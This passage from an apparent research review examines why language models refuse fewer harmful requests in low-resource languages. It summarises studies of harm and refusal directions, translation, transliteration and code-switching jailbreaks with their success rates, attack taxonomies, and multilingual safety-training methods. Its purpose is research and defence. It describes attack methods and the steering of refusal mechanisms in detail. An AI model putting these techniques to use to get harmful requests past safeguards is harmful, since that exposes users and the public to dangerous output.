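| A mid-resource language | 2.5 | 69% |
| A low-resource language | 1 | 16% |

The mean harm signal falls by 1.5 at each step, but the refusal rate falls by 29 percentage points at the first step and 53 at the second. A steady weakening of the signal can therefore look like a sudden collapse in refusals.

The low refusal rate in the low-resource language doesn't show how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 0 in English and −3 in the low-resource language. The averages for harmful and harmless requests then differ by 4 in both languages, so the model separates them equally well. It refuses too few harmful requests in the low-resource language only because all the scores there are lower. Lowering the threshold to −1 for that language would restore a 98% refusal rate for harmful requests,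 and the model would refuse only 2% of harmless ones.

Now suppose harmless requests in the low-resource language also have an average score of 1. The model still refuses 16% of harmful requests, but it also refuses 16% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold to −1 would make it refuse 98% of both. No threshold can fix this, because the score doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. The model would have to learn to recognize harm in that language.

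### Which of the two failures occurs?

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* finds both weak and missing signals in real models, but argues that weak ones are more common. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

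The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages studied. They estimated how often a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. This figure exceeded 85% in most languages, including some in which the model usually failed to refuse. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though more of it was needed in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

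The researchers also set a separate threshold for each low-resource language. Using just one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones in that language often made the score a noticeably better classifier. This suggests the score already contained the signal, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

Llama's results in Swahili look like the case in which all the scores are lower. It refused only 38.6% of harmful prompts, but its refusals were selective, since it refused just 0.8% of harmless ones. Qwen's results in Yoruba look more like the case without useful information, since it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones.

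A threshold that is too high for low-resource languages is only part of the explanation. The researchers built a system that added the harmfulness direction whenever their classifier labelled a prompt harmful, then examined the harmful prompts that the models still answered. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these. In Qwen, it had recognized 68% of them and the system had added the direction, but the model answered anyway. In those cases, either the added signal was too weak or something after harm detection had also failed.

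The exact refusal rates depend on the judge. In this study, Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful Yoruba prompts, while Wang and colleagues' results imply about 43% for the same model on what appears to be the same test set. A human check found that the study's judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled too many answers as refusals. The harm scores don't depend on the judge, because they rely only on the prompts' original labels.

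The harmless prompts in this data set are ordinary instructions that have little to do with the harmful ones, which may make the models look better at detecting harm than they are. A score could separate a request about weapons from a request for a recipe because the topics differ, even if the model can't distinguish a dangerous question about weapons from an innocent one.

Ifebi and colleagues set a harder test by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has nearly the same wording. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B to tell the two apart. For plain translations, the probes did well in the top three of the study's four resource tiers, including the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), where the models often complied with harmful prompts. The researchers call this subthreshold activation,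 meaning that the model represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal.

In the lowest tier, the harmfulness representation itself deteriorated. For Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy was close to chance in the later layers of all three models. For Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely throughout. Most failures in the study were mixed, combining a weak representation of harm with an insufficient refusal signal. The researchers found no case in which the harm signal was strong enough but the refusal mechanism suppressed it.

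The two studies seem to disagree about Yoruba, even though both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their different harmless prompts could explain much of this. They also measured different layers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* took its scores from the layer where the direction most affected refusals, near the middle of each model, while the other study's probes did worst in the later layers. The signal might be present in the middle layers and fade before the model starts to reply.

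### A larger model built for Indian languages

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, on harmful prompts and matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Halfway through the model, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

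Ifebi and colleagues found much less agreement between languages, with the harmfulness representations for the lowest-tier languages nearly at right angles to the one for English. The two studies used different languages, models and methods. Kompella and Mahajan compared differences between averages, as in calculating the refusal direction, while Ifebi and colleagues compared the weights of their probes. Many sets of weights can separate the same two groups almost equally well, so probes can look unrelated even when the models represent harm similarly across languages.

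Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam's safety gap does not come from a failure to detect harm. They took harmful Indian-language prompts that the model had answered and added the harmfulness direction at every step of its reply. The model then refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless prompts treated the same way. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts.

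The result also fits the simpler explanation that the harm signal was too weak. In the Indian languages, the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was only about 60% to 67% as large as in English. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, as expected from the threshold example.

There is better evidence for a later fault in how Sarvam produces its refusals. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, or experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely linked to harm. Halfway through the model, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two. They suggest this as a possible cause of the gap, but have not shown that using different experts makes refusals less likely.

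They also identified a component in Sarvam's last layer that works against refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless prompts. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. So changing this component can make Sarvam refuse more without improving how it represents harm, but that doesn't prove the component caused the language gap.

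A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Its harm-related experts also overlapped most in the middle layers and no more than expected by chance in the last. The researchers tested the effect of adding the harmfulness direction only on Sarvam.

### Transliteration and code-switching

Changing the script or mixing languages might affect the model differently from plain translation. Ifebi and colleagues found a separate pattern of jailbreak success for each.

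Plain translation attacks succeeded more often in lower-resource languages. Their average success rate against Llama rose from about 8% in the highest-resource tier to over 70% in the lower two. Repeated machine translation, or translationese, followed a similar pattern but often worked better than plain translation in the middle tiers. In Hindi, the success rate against Llama was 15% for plain translation and 48% for translationese.

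Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and manipulation in the second tier, but in only 31% in the third. For Qwen, the share fell from 88% to 50%. The researchers take this drop as a sign of a threshold. The invented example shows why a threshold is plausible, but the drop could also come from which languages they put in each tier.

Transliteration worked best on languages that don't normally use the Latin alphabet. When Ifebi and colleagues wrote Hindi and Korean prompts in Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 99% of them in each language. They suggest that the change of script destroys the model's representation of harmfulness before it can trigger a refusal. They infer this from the model's behaviour, because their main measurements inside the models used only plain translations.

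Some of the transliteration results are hard to accept. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should change little beyond accents and dots. Yet Yoruba attacks on Qwen succeeded 75% of the time with plain translation and 0% after conversion. Losing the accents might confuse the model, but the study counts every coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a success, which would normally include a confused answer. Perhaps Qwen replied that it couldn't understand, and the automatic judge labeled this a refusal.

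The Russian figures are also odd. The paper reports that Qwen's success rate for Russian in Latin letters is 48 percentage points below its English baseline, so that baseline must be at least 48%. Wang and colleagues found that the same model complied with fewer than 10% of harmful prompts in plain English. Either the baseline isn't ordinary English or the two studies measured very different things. Russian is also an exception to the claim that transliteration works best on languages with non-Latin scripts.

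The success of code-switching depended less on a language's resource level. The researchers translated only the words that made a request harmful and left the rest in English. On Llama, this succeeded for 82% of prompts with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. They suggest that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language it is reading, but they haven't tested this directly.

A simpler explanation is that the model may not understand the harmful part of the request, because code-switching puts that part in the language the model handles worst and the instructions in the language it handles best. One of the study's examples asks for a letter inciting violence against a group, with only the words about inciting violence translated. A model that can't interpret those words might write a friendly letter, which would still count as a successful attack. The success rates can't show how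 often this happened.

Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are still correlational. A direct test would replace the activations from a code-switched or transliterated prompt with those from its English original, one layer at a time, and record which replacements restore refusal.

### What each view can claim

The refusal direction provides the strongest support for the generalization view. Removing a direction found in English, German or Thai makes models stop refusing in many other languages, which is hard to explain if each language has its own safety mechanism. This result also fits the single safety factor that Zhang, Patel and colleagues inferred from behaviour alone. The refusal mechanism seems to be available even in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful prompts in those languages seldom activate it.

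Defenders of the separate-threat view can reply that a shared mechanism gives little protection if requests fail to reach it for different reasons. A model may represent harm clearly in Hindi but too weakly to trigger a refusal, and hardly represent it at all in Guaraní. Lowering the refusal threshold could help in Hindi but not in Guaraní. The right adjustment can also depend on the language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a classifier adjusted with examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others in Gemma, but much less well in Llama.

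Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks in English also differ in whether the model still represents the harm, so having several ways to fail doesn't by itself make language special. To apply the cause test, researchers would need to measure the harm and refusal signals in the same model for a Yoruba translation, a cipher, a poem and a past-tense question, which none of these studies does. If the harm signal faded for the Yoruba translation and the cipher but stayed strong for the past-tense question, the translation would have more in common with the cipher than with the past-tense question, and "distribution shift" would refer to two different faults.

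## What would make language shift an attack class of its own?

People who secure ordinary software keep separate catalogues of attack techniques and of the weaknesses that let attacks succeed. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a widely used example of each, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) for techniques and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for weaknesses.

Suppose a website rejects any input that contains a forbidden command. An attacker may get past this check by writing the command in an unusual character encoding, if a later part of the program converts it back into ordinary text. CAPEC has separate entries for attacks that use different encodings, while CWE has an entry for a weakness they can all exploit, which is checking the input before converting it to a standard form. Converting the input before checking it stops all of these attacks, so the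 programmer doesn't have to think of every encoding and block each one separately.

An "attack class" could be an entry in a catalogue of techniques or in a catalogue of weaknesses. Translation easily qualifies as a technique, and the only question is how finely to divide the entries. A catalogue could have one entry for all rewordings, one for translation, or one each for translation, transliteration and code-switching. The language gap would qualify as a separate weakness only if it passed the cause test, meaning that it came from a different fault from the ones that ciphers, verse and past-tense questions exploit.

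One technique can also exploit several weaknesses. A catalogue of weaknesses might list the weak harm signal in Hindi and the nearly absent one in Guaraní as separate faults, and some English jailbreaks could fall under each. Translation would then be one technique that exploits two faults, neither specific to language.

### Where existing schemes put translation

Several groups that classify attacks have already had to decide where translation belongs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is the first entry in a ranking of the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models, published by the non-profit foundation OWASP. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* is an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language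 Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by the gap in training that each one exploits.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Where translation goes | Grouped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Attacker's goal, then method | Mismatched generalization | Base64, Morse code, Pig Latin, synonyms |
| OWASP | Type of risk | Last of nine example scenarios | Base64, emojis |
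| MITRE ATLAS | Technique | One of nine common jailbreak strategies | Base64, euphemisms |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Gap in training | Mismatched generalization | Ciphers, pictures made of text characters |

None of the four gives language a category of its own. NIST comes closest, because translation is its only example of a "prompt-level transformation", but that category is still a subdivision of mismatched generalization.

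These four classifications should not be counted as four endorsements of the generalization view. NIST and Peláez-González and colleagues both take the category of mismatched generalization from Wei and colleagues, who never tested plain translation. Both repeat that inference without adding evidence, and NIST writes only that a less common language "may" lie outside the safety data. OWASP and MITRE seem to group translation with encodings because both disguise a request, but this similarity in technique is weak evidence of why the attacks work.

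The schemes also mix two meanings of "class", a type of weakness and a type of attack. OWASP describes prompt injection as a vulnerability, but most of the nine scenarios on the same page are things an attacker might do. MITRE's example of translation is asking the model to describe something in another language, which changes the language of the answer but not necessarily that of the request. That might get a harmful answer past an English-only filter, even if the model interpreted the English request correctly. This weakness differs from a failure to refuse in Zulu, although both fit under translation. In the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) maps the risks to CWE as well as to ATLAS and NIST, which may encourage people to separate weaknesses from attacks.

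Peláez-González and colleagues come nearest to a catalogue of weaknesses. They sort jailbreaks by what the safety data leaves out rather than by how an attacker builds the prompt. If the data contains no examples of a kind of unsafe request, they call the resulting failure mismatched generalization, and if it contains some but too few, they call it a lack of robustness.

That distinction is hard to apply to languages. Zhang and colleagues found inconsistent refusals in low-resource languages, which suggests that safety training had reached those languages, but only weakly. If so, many cross-lingual jailbreaks would come under lack of robustness rather than mismatched generalization, where Peláez-González and colleagues put them. Experts disagree even about simpler cases. NIST puts replacing a word with a synonym under mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues put it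 under robustness.

Mismatched generalization attacks also differ in where a defence can act. When the attacker disguises the request, a developer can check the text before the model reads it, check the answer afterwards, or both. When the attacker instead tampers with the start of the model's answer, checking the request is little help, and the developer has to limit what users can change. By this measure translation belongs with ciphers, because a developer can use the same two checks against either, though they may not work equally well on Zulu and on a cipher.

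### Cheap, easy and hard to block

The best practical argument for a separate class is that cross-lingual jailbreaks are much easier to carry out than some other attacks. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes jailbreaks through low-resource languages and code-switching as "low-cost", and Welo Data argues that anyone with a standard translation tool can carry one out. By contrast, NIST describes a type of attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, often using an open model's internal calculations to guide the search.

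An attacker can also automate translation, but MITRE notes that attackers have automated other manual strategies too. Translation isn't the only cheap method either. MITRE says people often publish jailbreak prompts that are known to work, and copying one is free, as is encoding a request in Base64.

The effort needed for one success also matters more than the effort needed for one attempt. In Marx and Dunaiski's tests, a single translated prompt mostly failed. If translation works once in 50 attempts, the attacker has to send 50 requests and read 50 translated replies to find the useful one. A program can still do this easily, but it is no longer a one-step trick that anyone can do.

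A more distinctive feature of translation is that a developer can't simply ban it. A developer could refuse every message in Base64 and inconvenience very few people, but refusing every message in Zulu would shut out the people who speak it. The developer instead has to tell an attacker's requests apart from many innocent ones in the same language by their meaning. This distinguishes human languages from codes, but it doesn't distinguish Zulu from English in the past tense, which a developer couldn't ban either.

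Translation may also defeat several safeguards at once. Many developers add a second model that screens requests or answers, and NIST warns that such detectors may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Two systems trained to recognize harm mostly from English text could easily fail together in Yoruba. Suppose that in some language a model answers 30% of harmful requests and its filter fails to flag 30% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, only 9% of harmful requests get past both. If the filter misses exactly the requests that the model answers, the figure is 30%, the same as with no filter.

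Human oversight has a similar limit. NIST lists monitoring users and banning those who appear malicious among the possible responses to these attacks. A reviewer who knows only English can read a suspicious poem and see that a Base64 string is odd, but needs a translation to tell a recipe in Hmong from a request for a weapon. A poor translation may remove the harmful meaning, as it did with some test prompts in MultiJail.

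How much attackers use translation in practice is hard to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, a category in which OWASP includes jailbreaks, would not make the 2026 top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare. Translated jailbreaks are especially unlikely to be recorded, because someone who privately gets a harmful answer in Zulu has no reason to report it, and there may be no damaged system for anyone else to find.

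### An attacker chooses the language

The strongest argument is that attackers choose their inputs, unlike a distribution shift that happens by itself. Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits a model's average error on requests drawn from a fixed target distribution, such as messages from Yoruba speakers. Instead of drawing requests at random, an attacker can look for the language in which the model is weakest, try again after a failure, and stop once something works.

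Suppose a harmful request has a 15% chance of success in each of ten languages. Someone who uses only one of the languages has a 15% chance of getting a harmful answer to it. For an attacker who tries all ten, the result depends on whether the same requests succeed in every language. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in k languages is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.15)^k

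If a request has a 15% chance of bypassing the model's safety training in each language and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it succeeds in at least one of ten languages is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, a request that fails in one language fails in all of them, and the chance stays at 15%.

Reality probably lies between these extremes, partly because some requests are easier to recognize as harmful than others. Suppose half of all requests never succeed in any language, and the other half succeed 30% of the time, independently in each language. The average success rate in one language is still 15%, but an attacker who tries all ten languages succeeds about 49% of the time. The table compares the three cases.

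| Languages tried | Independent outcomes | Half the requests never succeed | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 42% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% | 15% |

A developer who knows only that the rate is 15% in every language can't tell which column applies. To find out, the developer has to record whether the same requests succeed in different languages, which the usual table of averages doesn't show.

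The columns also differ in how much a partial fix achieves. If the developer eliminates the failures in five of the ten languages, the average rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, and speakers of those five languages are fully protected. An attacker can still use the other five. Their chance of success falls from 80% to 56% if the outcomes are independent, and doesn't fall at all if they are perfectly correlated. A drop in the average rate can therefore overstate how much protection against attackers has improved.

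When Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, 79% of their requests succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84%. If every successful request had also succeeded in Zulu, it would have been 53%. The actual rate was much closer to the independent case, which roughly suggests that each extra language gave an attacker a nearly independent chance of success.

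Other kinds of rewording may give an attacker fewer independent chances of success. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of requests at the first attempt and 88% within 20. Three independent attempts at 57% would have reached 92%, so most of the later rewordings must have failed on the same requests. If languages and rewordings do differ in this way, that is a good reason to treat language shift as a separate class, because it means testers can't learn much about one language from another.

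But the two studies used different models, requests and judges, and the near-independence between languages could have more ordinary causes. Translation errors differ between languages, so a request that lost its harmful meaning in Hmong might have kept it in Zulu. Models also sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. If that explains the gain from using four languages, an attacker could do nearly as well by sending the Zulu version four times. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one model the same requests ten times in one language, once in each of ten languages, and in ten English rewordings. If the ten languages produced clearly more successes than ten attempts in the best single language, repetition alone could not explain the benefit of switching languages.

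Persistent attackers also risk being noticed, because many failed requests in many languages make an unusual pattern for one account. NIST mentions limiting the number of queries as one way to make attacks harder. But it also warns that current tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve. A test that sends each request once in each language and reports only averages will underestimate this whenever the outcomes are not perfectly correlated.

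### Harm without an attacker

In Deng and colleagues' unintentional scenario, the safeguard fails without an attack. A Swahili speaker might get a dangerous answer that the model would have withheld in English.

Security schemes handle this case inconsistently. NIST defines misuse attacks by the attacker's intent to get around restrictions, so the Swahili speaker falls outside the definition. OWASP allows a prompt injection to be unintentional. Its example is a job applicant who uses a language model to improve a résumé, unaware that the job description contains an instruction meant to expose applications written with AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the definition in the 2026 edition also covers input from both legitimate and malicious users. OWASP's category is therefore wide enough to include the Swahili speaker, but its only scenario about languages involves an attacker using them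 to evade filters.

Putting an attacker in the example affects which fix looks sensible. A security team that finds its model weakest in Swahili might make it refuse more readily in that language, limit the number of messages or close suspicious-looking accounts. Each of these measures could reduce misuse, and a model that refused everything in Swahili would fully pass a security test. But each would also make the product worse for the people with the most reason to use Swahili, and NIST acknowledges that usage restrictions can limit good uses.

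The label also narrows what people look for. Digital Trends, summarizing a 2026 report by the news site Rest of World, describes machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The article argues that companies judge safety largely by standards set in richer countries, so the same product can protect two users very differently. No jailbreak test would have caught these translation errors, because a patient's question about antibiotics is harmless in every language. Refusing to answer it would also be a failure.

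The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in English and Persian during the 2026 Iran war. According to Israel National News, the ADL gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts and collected 800 answers between 9 and 30 March. All four chatbots rejected antisemitic claims less effectively in Persian. Nearly every English answer from Gemini acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism, but its Persian answers rarely did. When asked in Persian whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian, several models treated this as a political science question and seldom mentioned antisemitism.

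The ADL study measured the quality of answers, not how often a model answered requests in Persian that it had refused in English. Some of its findings aren't about safeguards. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers contained none, and Gemini discussed the war by name in English but described only a hypothetical conflict in Persian. A model that searches less in Persian, or has less recent Persian text to draw on, would show both differences even if its safety tuning had no fault. The study also used only eight prompts, all on closely related subjects, so it can't show how large the gap is for other topics, however many answers the ADL collected for each prompt.

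Still, the study identifies a harm that a count of jailbreaks would leave out. Persian answers to questions about the war were shorter and vaguer than the English ones and gave fewer sources. Daniel Kelley, who directs the ADL centre that carried out the study, said the English and Persian answers were "not the same product". He was describing unequal service, which a defence designed to stop attackers would not fix.

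Here a catalogue of weaknesses is more useful than a catalogue of attacks, because a weakness can hurt people even if nobody exploits it. A developer could record "refuses too rarely in Swahili" as a single fault, and note that both an attacker with a translation tool and an ordinary Swahili speaker can trigger it. The developer would then have to check how any fix affects both of them, which rules out refusing everything in Swahili. The errors in Tigrinya and the evasive answers in Persian would need separate entries, since a model that refused every harmful request in those languages could still have both problems.

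## Does safety training carry over from one language to another?

A developer who wants to fix weak refusals in Swahili must decide whether to collect Swahili safety data. If language is a separate problem, safety examples in English or Thai will do little for Swahili. If safety tuning generalizes too narrowly, better training in a few languages should also help the languages left out. Researchers can test this by leaving some languages out of training and then measuring refusals in them. They also need to test harmless requests, to check whether the model is refusing everything.

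### Early claims and what they measured

Model developers claimed early on that training carries over between languages. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, trained mostly on English instructions, sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But a model can learn to follow instructions in Swahili without learning to refuse harmful ones, and cross-lingual jailbreaks exploit this. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite work from that year by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and note that researchers designed most such training methods and their tests mainly for English and other high-resource languages.

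Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on English preference data to produce less toxic text, and toxicity also fell in other languages. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* as evidence that safety training can work in languages it never included.

Training a model to avoid toxic output may carry over to other languages more easily than training it to refuse harmful requests, because avoiding toxicity is a simpler task. In a typical toxicity test, the model continues a piece of text and researchers check the continuation for abuse. The model can do well by avoiding abusive language everywhere, without judging whether the prompt is harmful. To refuse well, it has to recognize a harmful request in the user's language and still answer a similar harmless one.

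A model can become more resistant to attacks while its output becomes more toxic. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tuning (further training on example answers) cut the multilingual attack success rate of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, from 10.3% to 3.0%, but raised its score on a multilingual toxicity test from 4.7 to 11.7, where lower is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 15.9% to 1.7% while the toxicity score rose from 4.4 to 6.7. Lower toxicity in French is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests in French.

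Shen and colleagues (2024) found that safety training brought smaller gains in low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite this work for the idea that safety failures in these languages come largely from uneven language coverage in pretraining. If so, even safety data in a low-resource language may achieve little until the model is better at processing that language.

### Training in many languages, testing in others

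*How I Aligned Your Model* reports a large test of whether safety training transfers to held-out languages. The researchers expanded 2,000 harmful English requests into many variants in 44 languages, then combined refusals of those requests with answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. They fine-tuned each model on this mixture, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models on different harmful requests in 59 languages besides English, 16 of which were absent from the safety data. The table shows the average attack success rate before and after both stages of training.

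| Model | Trained languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones, which is evidence against the idea that every language needs its own data. Many of the held-out languages have close relatives in the training set, which could explain some of their improvement. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. But Basque and Georgian have no relatives there, and Llama's rate still fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian.

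Two African languages, Zulu and Hausa, are exceptions to the averages. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without them, its average for the held-out languages would be about 1.4%, close to the rate for the trained ones. Its rate fell far more in the African languages included in the training, from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. So for Apertus, data in the language itself seems to have mattered in the kind of language where refusals are often weakest. Llama's rate fell much further in Zulu, from 26.9% to 6.4%, so the need for such data also depends on the model.

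Including a language in the training data does not guarantee that the model will be safer in that language either. The success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Perhaps the harmless examples taught Olmo to write usable Amharic faster than the refusals taught it what to refuse, but the researchers did not test this.

These results show that safety training in 44 languages helps in other languages, but they don't establish that a few languages would be enough, because the researchers did not train a comparable model on English alone. The researchers do mention a separate study, RefusEU, which they say found that refusal training only in English transfers unevenly.

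### Training in three languages

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *LASA*. They used safety data in only English, Chinese and Korean, then tested ten languages. They compared their own method, also called LASA, with ordinary fine-tuning and several kinds of preference training. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail for two models, with Korean as the example of a language in the safety data.

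| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Fine-tuned | LASA | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Fine-tuned | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (trained) | 37% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Thai (held out) | 17% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali (held out) | 39% | 16% | 5% | 27% | 13% | 5% |
| Swahili (held out) | 46% | 38% | 8% | 56% | 51% | 13% |

Ordinary fine-tuning carried over to Thai almost completely, to Bengali partly and to Swahili hardly at all. Preference training did better in Swahili on Llama, where the best methods lowered the rate to 19%. On Qwen, every standard method left the Swahili rate between 44% and 57%.

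LASA cut the Swahili rate to 8% and 13% using the same three languages as the standard methods. This counts against the idea that lowering the Swahili rate requires Swahili data, which the standard methods' results alone might suggest.

LASA connects refusals to the part of the model where requests with the same meaning look most alike. To find it, Yang and colleagues ran the same requests through the model in several languages. At each layer they calculated one silhouette score with the activations grouped by meaning and another with them grouped by language. They chose the layer L that maximizes the difference:

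S(meaning, L) − S(language, L)

In the seven models examined, this layer was between 43% and 68% of the way through the model. In earlier and later layers, the activations grouped mainly by language.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to use the activations at that layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and trained the main model to use the classifier's output when it replies. If a Swahili request and its English original have similar activations at this layer, a classifier trained on English can recognize both. When they attached the classifier to Llama's last layer instead, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from the best standard method.

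The method still depends on how well the model understands the language. In the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the gains shrank as scores rose. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve that explains 98.8% of the variation, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can easily fit a handful of models from one family, so its exact shape means little. The general relationship is still plausible and is consistent with the idea that pretraining limits what safety training can achieve.

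*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is less hopeful. It found that prompts in low-resource languages, whether literally translated or culturally adapted, were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that models use for safety in English. This evidence is correlational, as the paper says. Both findings could hold if the connection is strong in some layers or models and weak in others. LASA's success suggests that training can sometimes make use of a connection that the model does not use on its own.

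### Using the English answer as a guide

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, take another route from English to other languages. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the two are copies of the same model, but the teacher gets more information:

- student: p(next token | request in Bengali)
- teacher: p(next token | request in Bengali, the same request in English, an instruction to reason in English)

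The English version of the request helps the teacher recognize the harm, and the teacher then answers in Bengali. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's, with more weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. The developer needs translated requests but no safe answers written by people or by another model.

Qin and colleagues trained on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and also tested six other languages. On MultiJail, the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Swahili rate to 50.8%.

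Results for Qwen3-8B look much worse, largely because Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks. The attack success rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to only 63.8%, of which invalid answers made up 57.1 percentage points and unsafe answers 6.7. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a usable answer in Swahili. More refusal data would not fix that, because the model is poor at Swahili.

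Both methods support the generalization view better than ordinary fine-tuning does. They improved safety in languages absent from their safety data by making better use of what the model could already do in English or another well-covered language. But their main results measure general ability, not how often models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the improvement could come from models becoming too cautious.

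### When multilingual data helps and when it backfires

The most direct remedy is to train on several languages at once. Deng and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2023. A language model generates safety examples and translates them, and the developer fine-tunes on the mixture. This avoids the cost of hiring native speakers, but mistakes in the examples or translations become part of the training.

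Li, Xu and colleagues trained a safety prompt and left the model unchanged. Developers normally write safety prompts as text instructions to refuse harmful requests, but Li, Xu and colleagues used adjustable numbers that the model processes as if they were text. Training changed these numbers so that the model's activations moved towards refusal for harmful requests and away from it for harmless ones. They trained on English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. For each language in turn, an extra term in the training objective pulled its activations towards the average of the other four.

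The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests in each language succeeded against OpenChat-3.5, an older open model. The single-language method is an earlier way of training a safety prompt, apparently used here with English data.

| Safety prompt | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 60 | 76 | 38 | 41 |
| Written in English | 7 | 23 | 41 | 25 | 45 |
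| Trained, single-language method | 4 | 12 | 22 | 35 | 50 |
| Trained, multilingual method | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The single-language prompt worked well in Danish and fairly well in Korean, but it hardly changed the Greek result and made the Irish one worse. On another model, Mistral-7B, the same method cut the Irish figure from 42 to 11, so whether it transfers to Irish depends at least partly on the model.

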